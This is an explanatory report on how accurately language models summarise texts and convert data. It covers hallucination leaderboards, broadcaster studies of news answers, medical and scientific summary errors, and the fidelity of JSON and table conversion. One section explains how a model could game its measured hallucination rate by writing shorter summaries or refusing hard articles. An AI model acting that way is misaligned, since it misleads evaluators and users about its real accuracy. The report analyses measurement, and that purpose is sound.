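| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | ±3.0 |

Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across the suite's four tests. The best score on the original version was 83.6%, but this isn't evidence of a decline, because that version tested older models and used different judges.

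The margins of error cover only chance variation between tasks, not mistakes by the judges, which are considerable. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall figures imply that the human raters accepted 252 responses (79%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 245 and GPT-5 only 205. The two judges' acceptance rates average 70%, below the human rate.

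The judges also often disagreed with the human raters about which responses were faulty. Gemini rejected 33 of the 68 responses that people had rejected, and GPT-5 rejected 46. Of the 252 that people had accepted, Gemini rejected 42 and GPT-5 rejected 69. If the judges were equally harsh on every model, a model whose responses always satisfied human raters would score only about 78%. This is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, and some of the human ratings may be wrong. Google DeepMind argues that the scores across its suite leave considerable room for progress, but the room for progress on grounding may be smaller than the gap between the scores and 100%.

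Jacovi and colleagues used several judges partly because models tend to favour their own output. In the original version, the three judges scored their own responses about 3% higher on average than those of other models. Neither judge in the current version comes from Anthropic or xAI, so Claude and Grok models may be at a small disadvantage. A bias of this size is too small to explain most of the gaps in the table.

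### Why the two benchmarks rank models differently

Gemini 3 Pro was outside Vectara's top 25 but came fourth of fifteen models on FACTS Grounding. GPT-5 came third, despite a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's articles. Vectara tested many small models that Cheng and colleagues did not, and its top-ranked model, Flash-Lite, is not among the fifteen. The two benchmarks also reward different behaviour.

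A model can do well on Vectara's leaderboard by writing short, cautious summaries, because the hallucination rate does not depend on how much of the article a summary covers. FACTS Grounding penalises responses that are too vague to be useful. Many of its requests also require the model to find and explain particular details in a document, which a general summary hardly tests. A model could be good at condensing a news story but poor at answering a specific question about a legal ruling.

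The judges also apply different standards. HHEM gives the whole summary a single score, and Vectara uses a cutoff of 0.5. The FACTS Grounding judges look for any unsupported claim, but exempt statements that don't need support. A polite closing remark should therefore not count against a response on FACTS Grounding. On Vectara's leaderboard, it breaks the instruction to output only the summary and may affect the HHEM score.

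Response length may explain much of the difference in overall level. If the error rate per claim were constant and 13.6% of ten-claim summaries contained an error, about 36% of thirty-claim responses would contain one. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the tasks in FACTS Grounding. The claim counts are invented for illustration, and some of those failures were evasive answers or mistakes by the judges, but the calculation shows that a model with much the same accuracy per claim could produce both results.

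The benchmark closest to the intended task is the better guide for choosing a model. Vectara's results are more relevant to someone who needs to summarise thousands of articles, and FACTS Grounding's to someone who will ask questions about contracts or patient leaflets. Neither is very informative about format conversion, where a model has to reproduce every value.

### Short summaries and refusals as ways to a better score

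A model can lower the share of its summaries that contain a hallucination by writing shorter ones. If 1% of its claims are wrong, cutting its summaries from ten claims to five reduces that share from 9.6% to 4.9%, even though its claims are no more accurate. Vectara's prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum. Vectara publishes the average summary length beside each hallucination rate, which helps readers spot this effect, but it doesn't adjust the rate for length. A shorter summary isn't necessarily worse, since it may leave out only unneeded details.

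Refusing to summarise the hardest articles also lowers a model's measured hallucination rate. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries of 800 easy articles and 25% of its summaries of 200 hard ones. That makes 90 faulty summaries out of 1,000, a rate of 9%. If it refuses all the hard articles, its rate falls to 5% and its answer rate to 80%. Vectara's launch ranking of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. The model could refuse 50 hard articles and still meet that threshold, but its hallucination rate would fall only to about 8.2%.

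Some refusals are correct. A passage containing only a menu bar and a cookie notice has nothing to summarise, and a model that summarises it anyway is likely to invent something. The answer rate alone doesn't distinguish correct refusals from evasive ones.

FACTS Grounding counts evasive responses, like the vague answer about wind energy quoted earlier, as failures instead of leaving them out. In the benchmark's original version, Jacovi and colleagues found that disqualifying such responses lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

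The filter was lenient, though, because a response failed the first stage only if all three judges considered it inadequate. In a trial on 450 responses, the published error rates imply that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones. Since all three had to agree, the filter could have caught at most about a fifth of them. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst responses so that the score would mainly reflect grounding. However, this meant a model could still raise its score by giving brief, safe answers, as long as they weren't vague enough for all three judges to reject.

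## What errors have been found in summaries of news, medical records and research papers?

Automated judges produced the rates in the previous section. They can score thousands of summaries, but the scores don't show whether an error would defame a police force or mislead a nurse. Journalists, hospital staff and researchers have checked smaller amounts of model output in their own fields and describe the errors more specifically. However, broadcasters tested chatbots on answering questions, which is not quite the same task as summarising a supplied text.

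### How broadcasters checked answers about the news

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. According to Tobitt's *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025), the BBC lifted its usual block on these AI assistants accessing its websites for the test and asked them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Other answers omitted qualifications. For example, ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote that a rise in the energy price cap applied across the UK, although the BBC articles they cited made clear that it did not apply to Northern Ireland.

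The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible. The answers were reviewed by 271 journalists, who didn't know which assistant had written each one, and the main results cover 2,709 answers. They counted a factual problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The broadcasters' project teams then checked for clear evidence of each significant issue, which guards against false alarms more than against missed errors.

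The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This is not a hallucination rate for summaries, because an answer could be wrong even if it reported its source faithfully. The assistants searched the web, chose their own pages and often combined several. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often merged articles published at different times into one misleading account. A user who pastes in a single article and asks for a summary avoids both problems.

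### Wrong facts, altered quotations and faulty sourcing

The 45% combines very different faults. This table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had a significant issue of each kind, calculated from the published counts. The quotations column covers only answers that contained a quotation.

| Assistant | Wrong facts | Faulty quotations | Faulty sourcing | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
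| Perplexity | 16% | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 20% | 72% | 76% |

Gemini has by far the worst overall figure but the lowest rate of wrong facts. Its problems were mostly with sourcing, which includes missing links, links to irrelevant pages and claims that the cited page doesn't support. In one answer for Radio France, Gemini attributed its claims to a radio segment but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Such errors are serious for a reader who wants to check the news, but matter much less to someone who has supplied the source.

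Another figure in the BBC/EBU report is a closer measure of faithfulness. Of the answers that used the participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it through a significant factual error or a faulty quotation. Journalists found significant factual errors in 464 answers. In 288 of those (62%), the assistant made at least one such error by misreporting an article it had cited from the journalists' own organisation. The remaining answers include errors that came from other publishers' pages or from no identifiable page.

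Some of the misreadings got the relation between facts wrong. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. In another case, a single word changed the meaning. ChatGPT reported that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference very relevant, though a less strict reader might let it pass.

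Quotations leave less room for argument. Quotation marks promise the exact words, so in the middle of a task that otherwise allows paraphrase they hold the model to a standard as strict as format conversion. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and the problems took several forms:

- *Altered wording.* The leader of the Unite trade union said that its members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity had her say that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", in quotation marks and under the heading "Key Quotes".
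- *Invented wording.* The same answer contained quotations from the union and from Birmingham City Council that were not in the cited articles, and that the BBC could not find anywhere else.
- *The wrong speaker.* A Ukrainian minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT gave the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited had the right name.

Perplexity's version of the union leader's words means much the same as the original, so a judge looking only for unsupported claims might well accept it. However, a newspaper that printed it would have to publish a correction.

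Tobitt reports that in the BBC's earlier study, eight quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, and 62 answers contained BBC quotations. The result is often cited as 13% of quotations, but that figure divides faulty quotations by answers, so the true share was lower if some answers contained several quotations. Eight cases are also too few for a precise rate. The larger study's 12% is the better estimate because it is based on 128 faulty answers, although it covers only problems that the journalists rated as significant.

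### Have news answers improved?

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give some idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance alone. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

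Two changes in method make the rounds harder to compare, and they probably had opposite effects. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have made the second-round results look worse. The broadcasters also had to finalise the questions further in advance for the second round, which may have made the results look better because fewer questions concerned developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

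When it announced the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October 2025 figures were still the ones being cited the following summer, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on an EBU event in Geneva. The figures describe products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, so they are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

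The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their articles and high error rates help their case. This calls for some caution about borderline ratings. It is less of a reason to doubt the quotations and factual errors that the BBC/EBU report prints beside the original wording, since anyone can compare the two.

### Invented readings in medical records

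Published error rates for medical summaries vary so widely that they are hard to use. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that spread could come from differences between models, documents and definitions, but the rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. By the formula in the previous section, a model that hallucinated in 1.47% of sentences would do so at least once in about 62% of 65-sentence notes, so both ends of the range could in principle describe the same model.

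Few researchers have examined how such errors would affect patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patient safety. Only two tested the model on data from an institution or population not involved in its development. Half used data from intensive care, and more than half looked only at a narrow task such as summarising radiology reports, so their results may not apply to an ordinary hospital ward.

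The checklist also cites a study by Van Veen and colleagues with a much more favourable result. Model-written summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were comparable to those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Both findings can be true, because a summary can be clearer and more complete than a doctor's and still include a drug dose that is not in the record, and that error may count for little in an overall comparison of quality.

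*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project in Taiwan in which several hospitals built a tool to help nurses brief the next shift. A model extracted patients' vital signs from the nursing system and put them in a structured form. During development and testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

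An average is an especially awkward addition because it may be arithmetically correct. If a patient's temperature was 36.8°C in the morning and 39.2°C in the evening, the average is 38.0°C. A nurse who saw only the average would think the patient had a mild fever and would miss that the temperature had risen to 39.2°C. The average does not belong in a field meant for a measurement, whether the model made it up (an extrinsic hallucination, in the terms used earlier) or calculated it from real readings (a debatable inference).

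The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review, correct and confirm every handover note. They still judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs, and the system now displays the recorded values directly. They kept the model for picking out abnormal findings from radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable, though this was their impression during testing and not the result of a controlled comparison. The division is sensible because ordinary software can copy recorded values without averaging them.

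### How summaries of research papers broaden the findings

In summaries of scientific papers, the error that researchers have measured most carefully is a subtle one, overgeneralisation. For example, a trial finds that a treatment helped the patients who took part, but the summary presents the treatment as effective in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this error and compared 4,900 of their summaries with the original texts. Unlike the news studies, this study put the source text in the prompt, so it tested summarising itself.

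Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts (the short summaries that open a research paper), half from general science journals and half from medical ones. The other 600 were of 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text's conclusions as broad if they contained any of three things:

- *A generic claim*, which has no quantity attached to its subject. "Parental warmth is protective" could refer to some, most or all children.
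- *A finding in the present tense.* One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In the summary by GPT-3.5, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- *A recommendation.* An abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

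The seemingly harmless change from past to present tense in the coffee example turns a finding about the people in the study, at the time they were measured, into a claim about coffee drinkers in general, including people much older or sicker than the participants. Dropping a qualifier also broadens a claim that was limited to a particular dose, period or group of patients.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions. Only 20 of the original abstracts did. The "plain" prompt asked for a summary, while the "accuracy" prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

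| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The paper's best-known figures seem more dramatic than these counts because they are ratios of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise steeply as the chance approaches 100%. The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts. The number of summaries with a broad conclusion was about four and a half times the number of abstracts with one (89 against 20).

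Expert human writers mostly avoided the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for other specialists. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the model summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the specialists' summaries. A university press office might have done worse than the specialists, since it has more reason to make a finding sound important.

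Some broad conclusions are not errors that would matter to a reader. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text and did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader claim. They also counted summaries that hedged with words like "suggests". Tense strongly affected their results. In their breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that went from narrow to broad conclusions equals the number that changed from past to present tense in every test. Recommendations that were not in the abstract, arguably the most dangerous change, appeared in no more than 5% of these models' summaries. The headline rates are therefore better evidence of a consistent pattern of phrasing than of how often a summary would mislead a doctor.

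### Asking for accuracy, and trying newer models

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, with a wide margin of error (1.1 to 3.3 times). DeepSeek changed most, from 46 summaries with broad conclusions to 87. A prompt that told models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

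Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop thinking of one, but they stress that this is untested. A simpler explanation could be that asking for accuracy makes models write longer summaries, which contain more conclusions. The result also applies only to the wording they tried, so a more specific instruction, such as "keep the past tense and state who took part", might not backfire.

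Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The difference was clear with the accuracy prompt, where the three newer models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek scored between 80 and 93 (higher is worse), while the two older GPT models scored 46 and 56. The pattern was much weaker with the plain prompt. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Claude's scores worsened from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions, although none of the three differed from the original abstracts by a statistically significant amount.

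The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the study doesn't show whether current ones also broaden findings. Greater capability doesn't necessarily prevent this error, since Llama 3.3 was far more capable than Llama 2 but broadened many more findings.

### Which errors a reader could have spotted

Readers could have spotted a few of the errors in these studies without the source. An answer that Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS in May 2025 described Francis as the current pope but also gave April as the month of his death. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, which people who follow the news would have noticed.

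The errors that worried experts most were usually harder to see. For example, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a British court quashed Peter Sullivan's conviction. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it materially unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint. The error is easy to miss because most people would expect the police to start looking for another culprit once a conviction is quashed.

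In an example from medical research, a trial concluded that dulaglutide, at two particular weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety, which the quoted conclusion had not mentioned. A doctor reading the summary would find nothing odd about it, because drug summaries often sound like that. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that such claims could lead doctors to choose unsafe treatments, but they did not have clinicians grade the harm, as the news study had journalists do for its errors.

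Few readers are likely to check the source. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The BBC/EBU report cites a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Feedback from the journalists also suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find.

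A summary of one supplied document is quicker to check, and a nurse at a handover has the patient's record available. But an incorrect average temperature of 38.0°C looks like any other reading, so the nurse would find the mistake only by comparing it with the recorded values. The summary would then have saved very little time.

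## What goes wrong when a model converts HTML, PDF or tool data into JSON or Markdown?

A person reading a summary might notice an odd price, but the program that usually reads a converted record won't. If `sale_price` contains 49.00, the shop charges £49.00 for the kettle, even if that price is wrong. Researchers have tested conversion from web pages, PDFs and the data that software tools return. Most of the failures they report are missing rows, misplaced values and files that a program can't read, though some of the tests couldn't detect invented facts.

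### Four steps from a page to a record

To turn the kettle page from the first section into JSON, software or a model has to clean the markup, find the records, assign values to fields and write the output. A model may do most of this in one pass, but the steps fail in different ways.

Cleaning is necessary because a real shop's page surrounds its few facts with menus, scripts and layout instructions, and the whole page may not fit into the model's input. Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *NEXT-EVAL*, report that full pages were often more than ten times as long as versions without attributes such as `class`, `id` and `style`. But attributes can carry facts. The kettle page uses an `<s>` tag for the old price, whereas another shop might write `<span class="old-price">`. Once the cleaning software removes that attribute, nothing shows that £49.00 is the old price and £39.00 the current one. A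 model that then picks £49.00 produces a wrong record without contradicting the text it received. Checking the record against the cleaned text would miss the error, so the check needs the original page. Scanned PDFs carry a similar risk, because text-recognition software may misread a digit before the model receives the text.

The model must next work out which pieces of text belong together. The kettle page has one product and two reviews, but a real page might also advertise a toaster with its own price. A model could attach the toaster's price to the kettle, merge the two reviews, or stop after the first review.

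Each value then has to go into the right field in the right form. *LLMStructBench* distinguishes missing keys, missing values and wrong values. It also separates out wrong values that differ only in type, such as the text "42" where the reference has the number 42. A program may be able to repair these. The page has no value for the warranty field, which is a different problem that the next section covers.

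Models often make mistakes when converting text to JSON, even when the JSON is valid. In *DeepJSONEval*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models texts on subjects such as tourist attractions and patients, along with schemas that averaged 17.5 properties. Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid syntax 99% of the time, but only 58% of its outputs were entirely correct. The other models got between 48% and 60% entirely correct. Deeper nesting made the task harder, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% entirely correct with three or four levels to 53% with five to seven. These models date from 2025, and their task was easier than converting pages from the open web, because a language model had already merged the original web documents into tidy prose.

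Finally, the model has to generate every bracket, comma and digit of the output. It may misplace a comma, reach its output limit or get stuck repeating itself. In *news-crawler-LM*, Stolzenburg, Golde and colleagues (2026) tested ReaderLM-v2, a small model built to convert HTML, and found heavy repetition in 92% of its outputs. Further training on news pages reduced this to 23%. *LLMStructBench* reports that choosing the right prompting strategy ensured valid structure for weaker models but also increased the number of errors in meaning.

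### Finding records by address

Kim and colleagues tested how well a model finds records without asking it to copy any text. They saved 164 real web pages containing 12,278 records, such as product listings, articles and table rows. They asked a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to return each record as a set of XPaths, which are addresses in the DOM tree. On the kettle page, `/article/ul/li[2]` is the address of Tom's review, the second item of the list inside the article.

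The model received each page in three formats:

- *Slimmed HTML* keeps the tags and text but drops the attributes.
- *Hierarchical JSON* presents the tree as nested JSON.
- *Flat JSON* lists each piece of text beside its full XPath.

Part of the kettle page would look like this in flat JSON:

```json
{
  "/article/h1": "Alder K2 electric kettle",
  "/article/ul/li[1]": "Priya, 5 out of 5: Boils fast and pours cleanly.",
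  "/article/ul/li[2]": "Tom, 3 out of 5: Works well, but the lid is stiff."
}
```

The scoring gives partial credit. If the model returns a set of addresses $P$ for a record whose correct set is $G$, the overlap is

$$\text{Overlap}(P, G) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

A program pairs the model's records with those in the correct answer so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Precision is this total divided by the number of records the model returned, and recall is the total divided by the number of records in the correct answer. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ now stands for precision and $R$ for recall. If a model found Priya's review but missed Tom's, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 about 0.67.

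| Input | Average tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slimmed HTML | 86,084 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Hierarchical JSON | 34,107 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Flat JSON | 116,698 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 3% |

In the last column, Kim and colleagues count a page as hallucinated if the model returned at least one empty record, meaning one with no corresponding XPaths. The 91% means that 150 of the 164 pages had at least one empty record. It doesn't measure invented facts, which the test deliberately rules out by having the model return only XPaths, so it can't write a false price. A page with hundreds of good records and one empty record counts the same as a page with only empty records.

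The gap between the F1 scores of 0.10 and 0.96 mostly reflects how hard it is to construct addresses by counting. Flat JSON supplies the addresses, so the model only has to choose the right ones and copy them. With slimmed HTML, it has to construct each address itself. To identify the 47th listing on a page, it must count the listings correctly and also get every level above them right. The gap doesn't show that Gemini misreads HTML, or that it would extract prices more accurately from flat JSON.

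MDR, a 2003 algorithm that looks for repeated structures in the HTML, had a "hallucination rate" of zero because it never returned an empty record. Its output was still almost useless, with an F1 of only 0.08.

The experiment suggests a practical design in which software gives the model a list of addresses, the model chooses from it, and ordinary code copies the text from the page. If the model chooses correctly, no digit can change during copying.

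### Filling in large forms from PDFs

*ExtractBench* tests the whole process of converting PDF to JSON. It has 35 documents totalling 2,076 pages, with 12,867 correct values that took people about 68 hours to prepare. Each field has its own scoring rule. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a name may be worded differently, such as "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation". The rule for names is more lenient than Singh and colleagues' exact matching.

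The scoring also distinguishes between a value that is present, an explicit `null`, and a field missing from the output altogether. For the kettle's warranty, some possible outcomes would be:

| Correct record | Model's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `null` | `null` | Correct |
| `null` | `12` | Hallucination |
| `24` | No warranty field | Omission |
| `24` | `12` | Wrong value |

A `null` warranty field means to the next program that the document gives no warranty, whereas a missing field might mean only that the model left it out. A simpler comparison might treat the two as the same.

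Six models each attempted all 35 documents: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table combines their results. If the JSON was invalid, every field in it counted as a failure.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Tokens in correct JSON | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 90% | 12.5% |
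| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 31 | 3,222 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial filings | 369 | 24,418 | 0% | 0.0% |

All 42 attempts at the financial filings failed. In 19 the model returned nothing usable, and in another 20 it left a comma before a closing brace, which strict JSON forbids. The 0% success rate is therefore evidence that the models couldn't reliably produce such a long record, but it is weak evidence of whether they misread the accounts. A program could remove a stray comma, but the figures might still be wrong.

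The filings also dominate the overall pass rate of 4.6%, because their huge schema accounts for 84% of all fields scored. Without them, the pass rate is 28.0%. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, but those outputs came mostly from the easier documents. Both Claude models scored zero on the ten credit agreements because Anthropic's service rejected them all under its 100-page limit on PDFs, not because of errors in reading or writing. The other four models got between 81% and 87% of the fields in those agreements right.

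Sports results have the widest gap between the share of output that is valid (90%) and the pass rate (12.5%). The pass rate is a poor estimate of how many facts the models changed. The schema nests athletes' records several levels deep, and *ExtractBench* scores lists as a whole, so a list can fail because the model arranged the athletes differently, even if most of its values are correct. The low pass rate still matters to a developer whose program expects a particular arrangement.

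The length of the output seems to matter more than the length of the source. Credit agreements average 137 pages, but the correct record is short, and the models that could process them did well. The schema for research papers has only 16 fields, but the output can be long because one field can list more than a hundred citations.

The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers switched on constrained decoding, which is meant to prevent errors such as stray commas. One reason is that the providers' services rejected some schemas, including the one for CVs. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements also fell, from 87% to 70%. On research papers, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 32% and GPT-5.2 from 6% to 51%, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the schema. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle schemas that these could not.

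### News pages and the problem of a reference answer

Stolzenburg and colleagues wanted a model small enough to convert large numbers of news pages cheaply. They trained it on articles that Fundus, a program with hand-written rules for each publisher, had already converted. The model produced JSON with fields such as the title, authors, publication date and text. They tested it on ten publishers that were not in the training data, leaving out pages still longer than 24,000 tokens after cleaning.

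| Model | Valid JSON | F1 on valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| news-crawler-LM | 53% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same data | 64% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, without this training | 14% | 0.02 |

This F1 score measures whether the model produced the expected keys, such as `title` and `authors`. An untrained model that scores 0.02 may have chosen other names or a different structure, so the score is weak evidence that it misread the articles.

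The reference answers also came from Fundus, whose decisions the trained models had learned to imitate. If Fundus leaves out a photo caption and another program keeps it, the other program loses marks even though the caption is on the page. Stolzenburg and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It may explain part of their model's lead on the simpler task of extracting plain text, where the model scored 0.67 for overlap with the reference and two conventional parsers scored 0.60. Those parsers follow fixed rules and don't generate text token by token.

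Stolzenburg and colleagues warn that their model sometimes fills in missing fields or produces plausible but incorrect metadata. Their scores don't measure how often this happens. An overlap score for a whole article would barely change if the model invented an author, because a name is only a few words among hundreds.

### Copying flight data into a table

Data from a tool should be easier for a model to present, because it already has rows and fields. Hoang tested this in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* with a travel assistant already in public use. The assistant received a list of flights from its search tools and a fixed instruction to present them, so it didn't have to choose flights or interpret a request. Hoang ran 50 queries with each of four ways of delivering the results, for a total of 200 trials.

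In three of the four methods, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a Markdown table, as JSON or through the provider's schema feature. Between 11% and 13% of cells counted as corrupted, whichever format it used. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none triggered an error message. On the longest lists, only the schema feature kept working, and it took 1.5 times as long. The other methods silently dropped rows or stopped partway.

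In the fourth method, software bypassed the model and sent the tool's records directly to the user's screen, alongside any text the model wrote. Every value was correct, as expected when nothing rewrites them, and the results arrived 3.8 times as fast as the Markdown version.

### What 12% of cells means for a row

Suppose each row describes a flight in six fields and each cell has a 12% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a whole row is right is

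$$(1 - 0.12)^6 = 0.88^6 \approx 0.46$$

So only about 46% of rows would be entirely correct. The true share could be anywhere from 28%, if no row had more than one wrong cell, to 88%, if all six cells were wrong in every affected row.

In practice, errors tend to occur together. A model that stops writing too early loses every cell of the remaining rows, and a model that skips a column boundary may shift several values at once. In *DeepJSONEval*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.7% on individual fields. If every output had 17.5 fields and errors were independent, only about 18% of outputs would be entirely correct. The actual figure was 58%, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer outputs.

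The scoring in the flight study adds to the clustering. An answer with the wrong number of rows scores zero for every field, even if the rows it contains are perfect, according to *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same scoring policy. If 44 of 50 answers were flawless and the other six each lacked one row, the average would still be 88%. The 12% shortfall is therefore not a reliable guide to how often a user would find a wrong departure time in a table of the right length.

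### Longer tables, more missing rows

The follow-up tested whether the number of rows affects accuracy. Hoang gave the assistant the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the flight list for each of six routes, always with the same request for afternoon departures. In one version of the assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the rows and wrote out the matching ones. In the bypass version, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and ordinary software selected and displayed the flights. The table shows the share of entirely correct answers, based on 18 attempts for each number of rows.

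| Rows supplied | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes out the rows | 83% | 72% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Bypass | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small, constant risk per row would produce much the same decline, although Hoang calls it a collapse. If each supplied row had a 3.6% chance of spoiling the answer, the expected results would be 83%, 69%, 40%, 16% and 3%. The model did better than that at 50 rows. Long tables may therefore fail more often simply because each row is another chance for an error, as with the long summaries discussed earlier.

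More capable models handled longer tables. GPT-4o-mini began to fail on tables with fewer than 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes up to 25 rows and still got half its answers right at 198 rows. Newer models might handle much longer tables.

In a related test with lists of different sizes, 96 of 99 failed answers listed the wrong set of flights, though every row was real and correctly copied. In one case, the model showed 55 flights instead of 74. When the user then asked for the afternoon flights, it returned 45 instead of 11. Errors like these can carry forward when a model works from its own earlier output, as a later section discusses. The model occasionally corrupted a flight number, for example by changing the end of a code from BR62 to BR68. It invented whole flights only when the search had failed to supply the list the user was asking about.

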